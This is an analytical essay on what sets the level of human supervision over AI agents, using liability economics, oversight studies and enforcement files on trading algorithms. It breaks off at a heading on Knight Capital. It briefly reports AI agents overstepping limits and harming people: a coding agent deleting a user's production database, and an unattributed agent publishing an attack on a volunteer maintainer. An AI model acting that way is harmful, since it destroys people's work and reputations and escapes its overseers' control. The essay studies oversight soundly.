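# What sets the level of human supervision over AI agents: the deployer's own losses or the harm to outsiders?

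## The question and the evidence that could answer it

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by acting on other systems. It edits files, fills in forms, sends messages or places orders, usually without a person approving every step. Banks, armies and car companies have been running trading algorithms, drones and driverless cars in a similar way for longer. Whoever deploys such a system has to decide how closely people will supervise it. Supervision costs wages and slows the work, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that much of an agent's value comes from working without it. An organisation therefore has to ration supervision. It could do so according to how much it would lose if the system failed, or according to how much a failure could harm people who have no part in the arrangement.

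A small engineering firm might use one agent for two tasks. In one, the agent edits the only copy of a database of the firm's test results. In the other, it searches public records for signs of misconduct by people who have never dealt with the firm, and emails its accusations to their employers. Both tasks use the same software, and neither action is easy to undo. A bad edit could destroy a year of the firm's work but would hurt almost nobody else. A false accusation could get a stranger fired, and the firm might never hear of it. One engineer has an hour a day to check the agent's work. Which task will the engineer check, and why? Some people would guess the database, because the firm would soon feel that loss. Others would expect a decent engineer to refuse to let the emails go out unread.

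### Terms

The deployer is the organisation that puts an automated system to work and decides how people supervise it. The supervision level is the amount of human attention and authority that the deployer applies to the system. There are four ways to measure it:

- staff per machine, which usually appears as a supervision ratio, the number of machines or agents for each human supervisor on duty;
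- approval rules, which fix the actions that need a person's consent beforehand (an arrangement with the name "human in the loop");
- review time, the minutes a person spends checking an action or its result;
- the power to stop the system, including how fast a supervisor can use it.

These measures can give different results. A supervisor who has a working stop button but oversees forty agents has plenty of authority and very little attention for each agent. The term "human in the loop" also does not describe a fixed amount of supervision. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or inspect the finished product, and sees different information in each position. Someone who approves a plan, for example, cannot catch an error in a command that the agent issues an hour later.

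The deployer's own stake is everything it expects to lose if the system fails: damaged assets, lost business, and the damages and fines it expects to pay. An outsider, or third party, is a person or organization, other than the deployer or its customers, that the system may harm. External harm, which economists call an externality, is harm to outsiders that the deployer does not expect to pay for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose orders change a rival supplier's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, the risk to workers. The supplier and the workers took no part in the decision to delegate.

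Legal liability counts among the deployer's own losses, even though the harm behind it falls on somebody else. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that, under US law, an organisation that delegates work can owe damages for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor its agent with reasonable care and a third party is harmed. It can also face vicarious liability, which arises from its relationship to the agent. A deployer that expects to pay such damages has a financial reason to protect outsiders.

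If liability were perfect, a selfish deployer and a public-spirited one would supervise their AI agents alike, so no record of their behaviour could show whether they were responding to their own losses or to the harm to outsiders. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard result. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer always pays for the harm, so x + p(x)h is also its own expected cost, and self-interest leads it to choose the same x. A negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if it took too little care, leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard correctly. Economists say that such a rule internalises the harm, because it makes the deployer bear a cost that would otherwise fall on outsiders.

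In practice, liability makes deployers bear only part of the harm they cause to outsiders. Suppose a false accusation costs a stranger $200,000 in earnings, and the stranger has a one in ten chance of tracing the deployer and winning in court. The deployer then expects to pay $20,000, and the other $180,000 is external. Courts could in principle close the gap by multiplying damages by ten, which is Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability. But the remedy fails when the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages owed, because liability beyond its assets adds no deterrence. It also requires that victims find the deployer at least some of the time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and degrades it for everyone else. The company can see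 the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

### Two hypotheses and where they part

The own-stake hypothesis holds that supervision depends on what the deployer itself stands to lose. The deployer pays the supervisors and benefits from the losses it avoids, so it has no financial reason to add checking that costs more than it saves the firm, even if the checking would protect outsiders. This doesn't require callous managers, because a stranger's lost job doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. If the hypothesis is right, supervision should increase with the price of the machine or the value of the data, and when courts or regulators make harm more expensive for the deployer. It should not change when more bystanders could be harmed, unless they can make the deployer pay.

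The outsider-harm hypothesis is that the level of supervision depends on how much harm could fall on outsiders, whether or not the deployer would pay for it. One reason to take this seriously is that, in the experiment behind *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, most people gave up more money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks an anonymous stranger would receive than to reduce the number they would receive themselves. Professional codes and public rules may also lead organisations to give weight to harm to others. The hypothesis predicts closer supervision of a cheap machine that could kill bystanders than of an expensive one in an empty desert. It also predicts that a cap on damages, with nothing else changed, would barely change supervision.

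Both hypotheses could be partly true, because a deployer may give some weight to both its own losses and the harm to outsiders. We would then need to know how much supervision changes when one of these changes and the other stays the same. The table sorts tasks for this comparison.

| | Little harm to outsiders | Great harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **High own stake** | Editing the deployer's only copy of a database. Own-stake hypothesis: close supervision. Outsider-harm hypothesis: light supervision. | Driving a costly lorry through a town. Both hypotheses: close supervision. |
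| **Low own stake** | Sorting old lunch menus. Both hypotheses: light supervision. | Sending accusations about strangers to their employers. Own-stake hypothesis: light supervision. Outsider-harm hypothesis: close supervision. |

Only the two mismatched cells, the database and the accusations, can tell the hypotheses apart. Both hypotheses predict close supervision of the lorry and neglect of the lunch menus, so more cases of those kinds would not help. There are real examples of both mismatches. Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The opposite mismatch fits an agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer (Willison, 2026). Nobody had claimed responsibility for it when The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

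Much of what organisations write about supervision doesn't clearly separate the deployer's own losses from harm to outsiders. A policy of "more oversight for higher risk" is evidence for neither explanation unless we know whose risk is meant. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, uses a single concept of risk to cover harm to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, and lets each organisation decide how much of it to tolerate. A firm could follow that guidance faithfully while thinking mostly of itself or mostly of others. Sorting real tasks into cells also takes judgment because, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet estimated the harm that an unreviewed agent action does in a real deployment.

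Engineers seem to have both concerns. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, who normally let a software filter approve the agent's actions. One engineer goes back to checking every call by hand when the agent touches production infrastructure, citing how catastrophic a mistake could be. Another reviews the agent's comments on code before they reach other teams. A third has barred the filter from approving messages to other people. These cases resemble the two invented tasks. But the interviews are customer testimonials on a vendor's site, and colleagues on another team are not outsiders, so we can't tell from them which concern engineers would put first if they had time for only one.

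### What else moves supervision

Other influences on supervision can be mistaken for one of the two causes, and the most mundane is probably the time it takes to check the agent's work. The engineer in the invented firm could compare the database before and after an edit in a few minutes, while finding out whether a stranger really falsified a diploma might take days. If the firm supervises the database work more closely, the difference in checking time may be enough to explain it, even if the firm's own potential losses play no part.

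Speed limits how closely people can supervise a system, whatever the stakes. No person can approve each order of an algorithm that trades in milliseconds. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once the chains of action grow long and complex, and recommends human decisions at chosen points instead. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A deployer that took this advice would supervise a proven agent less than a new one with identical stakes. That difference would reflect reliability, and would not show whether the deployer was responding to its own losses or to the harm to outsiders.

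Regulation is harder to separate out, because it can turn harm to outsiders into a loss for the deployer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. Even when a deployer complies, the legislature may have set the level of supervision to protect outsiders, while the deployer provides it to avoid a fine. A deployer that does more than the rule demands, or ignores it where fines are small, would be more telling.

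Legal analysis can also treat the two invented tasks alike. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists both emails to third parties and changes to production databases as irreversible actions for which checking afterwards may not be enough. It calls for real-time intervention when the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. The accusations could easily meet that threshold, while the firm's test results probably could not. But a deployer that looked only at irreversibility would watch both tasks closely, so its supervision would not show whether it was concerned about its own losses or harm to outsiders.

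A deployer's own losses include business lost through a damaged reputation, which a count of fines and damages alone would miss. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices responded when British regulators announced penalties, and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. In a VoxEU column of the same title, they report that these losses followed only misconduct that hurt customers or investors. When the victims did not trade with the firm, as in tax evasion or environmental crime, the announcement had no effect on the share price. This evidence comes from financial penalties between 2001 and 2011 and may not carry over to AI agents, and a bad enough scandal about harm to strangers might still drive customers away. But the finding is a good reason to consider harm to customers separately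 from harm to outsiders, since a company that supervises its customer-service agent closely may only be protecting its sales.

Where no law applies, managers' moral concern is the most likely way for harm to outsiders to affect supervision, but it varies between people for reasons unrelated to the task. A scrupulous manager may check everything, including harmless tasks. Delegation may also weaken moral concern. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, 95% of people were honest when they reported a die roll themselves, even though they earned more for higher numbers. Only 12–16% stayed honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Cheating an experimenter out of small sums is different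 from leaving a bystander unprotected, so the result bears on supervision only by analogy. But it suggests that the generosity people showed in the electric-shock experiment, where they made the choice directly, may weaken when they act through an agent.

### Supervision on paper and in practice

Requiring a person to approve each action doesn't ensure that they read what they approve. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and they stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with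 its own filter, and the testers were not working on their own projects. They had almost nothing to lose, and the own-stake hypothesis predicts that attention should lapse under those conditions. People guarding their only database might do better. Users do push back elsewhere, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, being able to control it, and intervening in time. A deployer can comply with a rule requiring human approval and still have none of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore proposes measuring whether supervisors detect errors, how well and how quickly they intervene, and how much mental effort supervision takes.

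Public documents rarely go that far. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, manuals and governance texts about agents. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, 6 showed a checkpoint before a consequential action, and 1 showed a way for someone to challenge an action. The sample was not representative, one person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo stress that undisclosed controls may exist. Still, the count shows that readers can often learn that an agent may affect outsiders without learning who, if anyone, would stop it.

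Each kind of record covers a different part of supervision. Written rules show what an organisation or legislature intended. Staffing records show how many people were on duty, but not what they looked at. Usage data are closer to actual behaviour but often omit what was at stake and for whom. Enforcement files and incident reports can show who was watching and what they did, but almost only for systems that had already gone wrong.

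## What economic models predict

Shavell's model of accidents, which builds on a 1973 paper by J. P. Brown, also applies to supervision if minutes of human review are treated as the precaution. It shows how exposed outsiders would be if a deployer cared only about its own losses, and how much the deployer would have to care about others to change that.

### The accident model

Suppose an agent is about to carry out a task, and the deployer can have someone check its work first. The deployer chooses s, the minutes of review, and each minute costs c in wages and delay. Without review, the task fails with probability p₀. Review reduces that probability to p₀·exp(−ks), where k measures how quickly checking finds mistakes. If k is 0.5, each minute removes about 39% of the remaining risk, so each minute reduces the risk by less than the one before.

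A failure costs the deployer L directly and does harm H to outsiders. Through damages and fines, the deployer expects to pay a share λ of that harm, somewhere between 0 and 1. Its total expected cost is therefore

cs + p₀·exp(−ks)·(L + λH).

The first term grows with every minute of review and the second shrinks. A deployer that minimises the total keeps reviewing until one more minute costs exactly as much as it saves:

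c = k·p₀·exp(−ks)·(L + λH).

Solving for s gives the private optimum:

s = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·(L + λH)/c).

If the term inside the logarithm is below 1, even the first minute of review costs the deployer more than it saves, so the deployer does none.

Society bears the whole harm, whoever pays for it, so the social optimum is the same formula with λ = 1. As long as the deployer does some review, it falls short of the social optimum by

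(1/k)·ln((L + H)/(L + λH)).

The shortfall disappears if the deployer pays for all the harm to outsiders or if there is none. It does not depend on c or p₀. Cheaper reviewers would lead the deployer to review more but would raise the social optimum by the same number of minutes.

The table applies the formulas to the database edit and the accusation email from the invented engineering firm. It uses illustrative values of 0.01 for p₀, 0.5 for k and $1 for a minute of review.

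| Task | Own loss L | Harm to outsiders H | Share paid λ | Review the deployer chooses | Review best for society | Chance of failure after the deployer's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database edit | $1,000 | $0 | – | 3.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 0.2% |
| Accusation email | $100 | $10,000 | 0.05 | 2.2 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 0.33% |
| Accusation email, no liability | $100 | $10,000 | 0 | none | 7.8 minutes | 1% |

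The email puts about ten times as much at risk as the database edit, yet the deployer spends a minute less reviewing it. Including both review and expected losses, each email costs society about $36 with 2.2 minutes of review and about $10 with 7.8 minutes. The deployer stops reviewing emails once λ falls to 1%.

The exact minutes depend on the exponential curve, which is assumed for convenience. But whenever each extra minute of review helps less than the last, a self-interested deployer will review most closely where L + λH is largest. Review time rises with the logarithm of the deployer's stake, so doubling the stake adds only 1.4 minutes in this example. A modest difference in review time between real organisations could therefore reflect a very large difference in stakes.

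### Why deployers pay for only part of the harm

The simplest reason for a low λ is that victims can't find the deployer, like the stranger who loses a job over an untraceable accusation. Harm may also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue. Shavell imagines a precaution that would prevent a harm entirely at a hundredth of the harm's cost. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, the victim won't sue and a self-interested injurer won't take the precaution. An agent that wastes ten minutes for each of a million people would do a lot of damage in total, but none of them would have a reason to sue. Courts may also award nothing for some kinds of harm, such as the distress of a false accusation, in which case λ is zero for that part of the harm even when everybody knows who caused it.

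The deployer may also be unable to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that an injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care. Above some level of wealth it takes some care, and more as its assets grow. Large companies can also have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses and spends too little on its safety.

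Limited assets make a deployer insensitive to the size of a disaster. Suppose the owner of the accusation agent can pay at most $500 in damages. The owner will review each email for 2.2 minutes whether a failure would do $10,000 of harm or $10 million, while the social optimum rises from 7.8 minutes to 21.6. If the owner can instead pay in full but victims find it only one time in twenty, λ stays at 5% however large the harm, and at $10 million the owner would review each email for 15.6 minutes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue for keeping these two problems apart, because earlier writers had used the terms as synonyms. The distinction also matters for interpreting evidence, because a firm whose supervision doesn't increase with the harm it could do to outsiders may be indifferent to them or may have very little money to lose.

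A negligence rule narrows the shortfall, because an injurer that takes due care is not liable. Shavell showed that this rule can lead injurers to take efficient care even when their assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. In the accusation example, if courts required 7.8 minutes of review, complying would be cheaper for the deployer once it expected to pay about 37% of the harm if found negligent. Under strict liability, a deployer that expected to pay that share would still choose too little review. But under negligence, a deployer that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how often it runs the agent. Even after 7.8 minutes of review, each email does about $2 of expected harm to strangers, so the deployer could send a million emails, do about $2 million of expected harm, and owe nothing.

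Insurance could make a poor deployer behave like a rich one, but poor deployers have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. In Shavell's model, risk-averse injurers with enough assets do buy full cover, and they take efficient care if the insurer can observe their care and price the policy accordingly. Shavell notes that this is easier with safety devices than with behaviour. Human review is a behaviour, so an insurer can confirm that the firm has an approval step but would struggle to tell whether the engineer reads the emails. Compulsory insurance would face the same difficulty, since *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe that care.

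### Whether the user or the developer is liable

The accident model has a single decision-maker, but courts could also hold the AI's developer liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models how this would affect supervision. Its "operator", who corresponds to the deployer, chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns V. In bad conditions, the risky action also causes third parties harm H, which is larger than V. An AI system recommends one of the two actions. With some probability the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise the recommendation is no better than chance.

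Before acting, the operator can pay to check the recommendation, and a check has some chance of exposing an unreliable one. If harm occurs, the operator also suffers a loss d, regardless of who pays the damages. This loss consists of the harm to its reputation and any weight it gives to the victims' wellbeing.

An operator that is liable for the harm has the right incentive to supervise, because it weighs the same benefit, checking cost and harm that society would. It checks only when the AI is moderately reliable. If the AI is very unreliable, the operator avoids the risky action whatever the AI recommends, and if the AI is very reliable, checking isn't worth the cost.

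If the developer is liable, the operator doesn't count H whenever it follows the AI's advice, so its λ in the accident model is zero. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4 and a 30% chance of bad conditions. A check costs 0.2 and exposes an unreliable recommendation 80% of the time. Their formulas imply that a liable operator checks whenever the AI's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. An operator that can pass the damages to the developer never checks and follows every favourable recommendation, because its expected reputational loss is only 1.2 and its gain is 4.

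A stronger concern for reputation restores some supervision, but not always at the reliability levels where a liable operator would check. If d rises to 20 and everything else stays the same, a liable operator checks an AI that is between 25% and 96% reliable, while an operator without liability checks one that is between 10% and 83% reliable. The operator without liability therefore supervises too much between 10% and 25%, where a liable operator would refuse the risky action outright, and too little between 83% and 96%.

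Better technology can end supervision that is still worth having. If the developer is liable and the AI's reliability improves from 80% to 85%, the operator stops checking and the chance of harm rises from 0.6% to about 2.3%. De Chiara and colleagues show that an improvement in the baseline technology can lower the combined profits of the developer and the operator, which in their model also measure social welfare when victims receive full compensation. Better technology can also end worthwhile supervision in the accident model. At λ = 0.05, the owner of the accusation agent stops reviewing once fewer than about 1 in 300 unreviewed emails would fail, but review would remain worthwhile for society until the rate fell to about 1 in 5,000.

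However, if only the operator owes damages, the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy, because operators can't see how much it has invested. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour developer liability once the AI is accurate enough for supervision to matter little. If operators could observe accuracy, operator liability would give both sides the right incentives. The paper assumes throughout that everyone can pay damages in full.

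A compromise would be to make the developer liable only if the operator has checked the AI's work. This encourages checking, but some operators may check only to shift liability. When courts can't see what a check found and the operator has little reputation to lose, it may pay for a check, discover that the recommendation is unreliable and go ahead anyway, because the developer is now liable. When courts can see the result, an operator engaged in a low-risk activity may still check purely for legal protection. In that case, the worse people are at spotting errors, the more attractive the check becomes, since a check that finds nothing leaves the developer liable. The number of approvals can therefore be a misleading measure of supervision.

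De Chiara and colleagues also consider what would happen without liability. The operator's choices would improve as it bore more of the harm itself, and an operator that bore all of it would behave exactly like a liable one. Their example is a firm that uses AI to build internal software and loses its own sensitive data, which is very similar to the invented database task. Because the firm bears that loss itself, no law is needed to make it check the work properly.

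The model by De Chiara and colleagues does not distinguish outsiders from customers. In a March 2026 revision, they recast the operator as an expert, such as a physician or lawyer, and the people at risk as patients and clients. The mathematics is the same, but d is probably much larger for patients, who can go to another doctor, than for strangers who never chose to deal with the operator.

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study the earlier decision of how much control an AI-powered product, such as a self-driving car, should leave to its user. In their model, the product also carries an extreme risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical, so makers give their products too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that courts can reduce this autonomy by making makers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents. This can benefit society even if it discourages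 some research and development.

Suppose every failure does $10,000 of ordinary harm, and one failure in a thousand also does $50 million of harm that nobody can pay for. The average failure does $60,000 of harm, so charging six times the ordinary damages would give the maker the right incentive to prevent failures in general. But it would give no incentive for research that prevents only the catastrophes, because the maker would pay $60,000 per failure whether or not it was catastrophic. This fits Chen and Hua's finding that liability can't achieve full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better.

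### When checking costs more than the work

The accusations take much longer to check than the database edit, so a minute of review is less useful for them, but the calculations so far have used the same k for every task. If k is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the social optimum for the accusation email rises from 7.8 minutes to 32, because the stakes justify a long check, while the deployer's choice falls from 2.2 minutes to zero. If the database edit were equally slow to check, the deployer would stop reviewing it too, which would also be best for society.

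In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this asymmetry. They distinguish the cost to automate a task, c_A, from the cost to verify the result, c_H. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering c_A, but the human time and experience needed for verification set a minimum for c_H. This widens the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check, which they call the measurability gap, Δm. They suggest that this is why AI first spread through chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what they call the Runaway Risk Zone.

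The accident model can show why running such tasks unchecked is rational for the deployer. Take a check that costs c_H and catches every failure. The deployer buys it only if

c_H < p₀·(L + λH),

while society would want it whenever

c_H < p₀·(L + H).

For the accusation email at λ = 0.05, the deployer's limit is $6 and society's is $101. The deployer will therefore skip a $50 check, although the check would prevent about twice that much expected loss. It will still send the email if the email is worth more to it than the production cost, c_A, plus $6. If the email is worth $20 and costs $1 to produce, the deployer expects to gain $13 and society expects to lose $82.

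Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality because firms keep the gains from unverified agents while the risk spreads to everyone else. They expect it to grow because automating junior work removes the training that produces expert reviewers, and experts who write down what they know help train their replacements. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the two systems may miss the same errors.

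These predictions are theoretical, and the claim that verification must remain expensive is open to question. Software filters and automated tests already check much of agents' work, and shared blind spots may prove manageable. Expensive verification alone also doesn't produce the externality. A deployer with λ = 1 would face the same $50 check, but it would see that the email wasn't worth sending, checked or unchecked. Unverified deployment becomes a problem for outsiders when checking is expensive and the deployer expects to escape most of the harm.

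### Paying people to stay alert

The models above assume that the deployer does the reviewing itself. In practice, it has to pay someone else to review attentively. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a more general version. The AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who exerts effort e catches it with probability q(e), so the final result is wrong with probability p·(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays only for observed accuracy, the cost of keeping the reviewer's effort above zero grows without limit as p approaches zero.

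The rarer an AI's errors, the larger the bonus an employer must offer to make careful checking worthwhile for a human reviewer. Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer $2 in effort and catches 80% of errors, while careless checking costs nothing and catches none. The employer pays a bonus B whenever the final result is correct. If the AI errs with probability p, careful checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 0.8p, so it is worthwhile only if 0.8p·B is at least $2. The bonus must be at least $25 when the AI errs one time in ten, $250 at one in a hundred, and $2,500 at one in a thousand. The reviewer collects it almost every time, because the AI is almost always right. An employer could recover the money by charging reviewers for the job, but few people would accept that.

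Bastani and Cachon see three rational responses: limit or delay the use of the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An employer could also observe effort in other ways, such as by planting known errors and paying reviewers to find them. According to the Wharton summary, AI should be predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

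This problem affects tasks that threaten the deployer as well as tasks that threaten outsiders. A firm could have a strong reason to protect its only database and still employ a reviewer who has stopped reading. The paid testers who stopped so few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study may have been in a similar position. Poor attention is therefore weak evidence about what the firm cares about. Its willingness to pay for better attention would be stronger evidence, because a large L gives the firm a reason to pay, while a large H does so only if λ is also substantial.

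### Reputation, licences and conscience

Deployers may supervise more than this example predicts, because legal damages are only part of what they have to fear and the people who run them may care about strangers. A small amount of either motive would change the result. If a false accusation also cost the deployer $400 in lost business, the deployer would review the email for 3.2 minutes, as long as it reviews the database edit. If instead one failure in a thousand led a regulator to withdraw a licence worth $1 million, the expected cost of each failure would rise by $1,000 and the review would last 4.2 minutes.

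Both effects depend on what the deployer itself could lose, so they protect outsiders only where harming them threatens the deployer's business or licence. The study of British financial penalties by Armour, Mayer and Polo suggests that the link between harm to outsiders and damage to reputation may be weak. The threat to a licence could be stronger, but many uses of AI agents require no licence.

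Moral concern can increase review even without such a link. Let μ be the weight that the deployer gives to harm it will not have to pay for, where 0 means indifference and 1 means that it counts a stranger's dollar as its own. The total weight on H then rises from λ to λ + μ(1 − λ). With λ at 0.05, a μ of about 0.04, or four cents on the dollar, is enough to raise review of the email to 3.2 minutes, the same as for the other task. Reaching the social optimum of 7.8 minutes would take a μ of 1. The choices of most participants in the electric-shock experiment would correspond to a μ of at least 1, but they were not managers deciding how to spend a firm's money.

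μ is 0 under the pure own-stake hypothesis and 1 under the pure outsider-harm hypothesis. Economic models can't establish which is closer to the truth, because they show what a deployer's incentives imply, not what firms do. Firms rarely know p₀, k or λ for a given task. Many probably follow habit, copy competitors or supervise whatever went wrong last time, and some may overestimate their liability and supervise more than the formula implies.

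The model does predict observable differences in deployers' behaviour. If a new law removed all liability for false accusations while the harm to strangers stayed the same, review of the email would fall from 2.2 minutes to zero with μ at 0. It would fall from 3.2 minutes to 1.9 with μ at 0.04, and stay at 7.8 minutes with μ at 1.

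## Enforcement files on trading algorithms

When a trading algorithm goes badly wrong, the regulator may publish the limits the firm had set, the alerts its staff received and what the error cost. These enforcement files show how firms supervised their systems. The outsiders are other investors, who may buy or sell at a price distorted by the firm's mistake.

### How an order reaches an exchange

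A large order usually passes through several systems before any of it reaches an exchange. A trader enters it in an order management system. An algorithm splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders, often spread over the day to disturb the price less, and a router sends them to exchanges. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes such a chain at Citigroup's London broker in its *Final Notice* (2024).

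The firm can stop an order at several points. A hard block rejects an order above a set size, and the trader can't override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. Once trading has started, software can suspend an order if the share price moves too far, and staff on a monitoring desk can investigate alerts and report problems. The exchange has its own limits and can pause trading altogether.

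In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost control of its router, which produced about 1,500 trades a second. At that speed, most human supervision has to happen in advance, when someone sets limits on how large or unusual an order can be before the machine stops. These limits are useful evidence because they are numbers we can compare with the firm's capital and with normal trading in a stock.

### Whom the Market Access Rule protects

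The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker's checks. In its guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, the SEC calls this "naked" access and expects the rule to end it.

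The rule requires brokers to have two kinds of financial control. Credit and capital thresholds cap the total amount that each customer and the broker itself can put at risk. Erroneous-order checks reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unusual price or size. The thresholds mainly protect the broker and anyone who would suffer if it went bankrupt. The erroneous-order checks also protect other investors, because a mistaken order can move a share price a long way without costing the broker much.

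Suppose a broker with $10 billion in capital receives an order to sell 5 million shares at $10 each. The order is worth $50 million, or half a percent of the broker's capital, so a limit based on capital would probably let it through. But if only 79,000 shares trade on a normal day, the order equals 63 days of trading and could make the price collapse. A limit based on capital alone can therefore protect the broker, but a limit meant to protect outsiders has to take into account how much the stock normally trades.

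The rule's wording blurs this difference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists both kinds of control under a single aim, limiting the broker's own financial exposure. The SEC's stated purpose also included protecting the finances of other market participants and the integrity of trading. But a manager who read only the operative paragraph could reasonably conclude that size limits were meant to protect the broker's money.

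### Loose limits at Merrill Lynch

Merrill Lynch applied a limit of 5 million shares per order to a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). The SEC found that Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, including two in which a share price fell by 99% and recovered within seconds.

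In one of these, Merrill used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company. A limit of 5 million shares could not have caught that order. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the case, adds that senior managers in the business units chose many of the limits. Merrill periodically checked that the blocks worked, but not whether the limits were low enough to be useful. In *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, now recommends that brokers go further by recording why they chose each limit and checking whether it would stop, for example, a large order in a thinly traded stock.

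The SEC's announcement gives no figure for Merrill's own losses, but they were probably small. A spokesman for Bank of America, Merrill's parent company, said that the exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that the bank knew of no client who had been harmed (InvestmentNews, *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes*, 2016).

The best-documented example is an order for Merrill's own account. Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, a copy of the exchanges' announcement, describes a trader trying to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko in the last minute of trading on May 17, 2013. Part of the order seemed to be stuck, so the trader entered another for 150,000 shares and told an algorithm to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges cancelled every trade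 at or below $87.56, which kept Merrill from selling some of its shares for almost nothing. As a result, it lost at most about $1.5 million compared with selling all 550,000 shares at the original price.

Merrill asked the exchanges to cancel trades as "clearly erroneous" more than 200 times between July 2011 and October 2014. A firm that can often reverse its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, but investors who traded during a disruption may still end up worse off. Those investors would struggle to prove their losses, which would rarely be large enough to justify suing. The legal scholar Yesha Yadav argues that liability fails in automated markets more generally. Merrill's loose limits are roughly what the own-stake hypothesis predicts for a firm that has little to lose when outsiders have more.

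Merrill's later behaviour also fits that hypothesis, but perhaps nobody had thought about how high its trading limits were. Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the SEC's investigation began. The threat of a penalty may have made tighter limits worthwhile. But if Merrill could cut a limit by a factor of 500 without much disruption to its business, tight limits would probably never have cost it much, and even a small concern for its own losses or for outsiders should have been enough reason to set them. The exchanges also found that two trading desks lacked the required capital thresholds at the deadline and that Merrill's credit limits for some customers were inadequate. These controls protect a firm's own money, so a firm that calculated only its own interest would not have neglected them.

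### Knight Capital's missing controls

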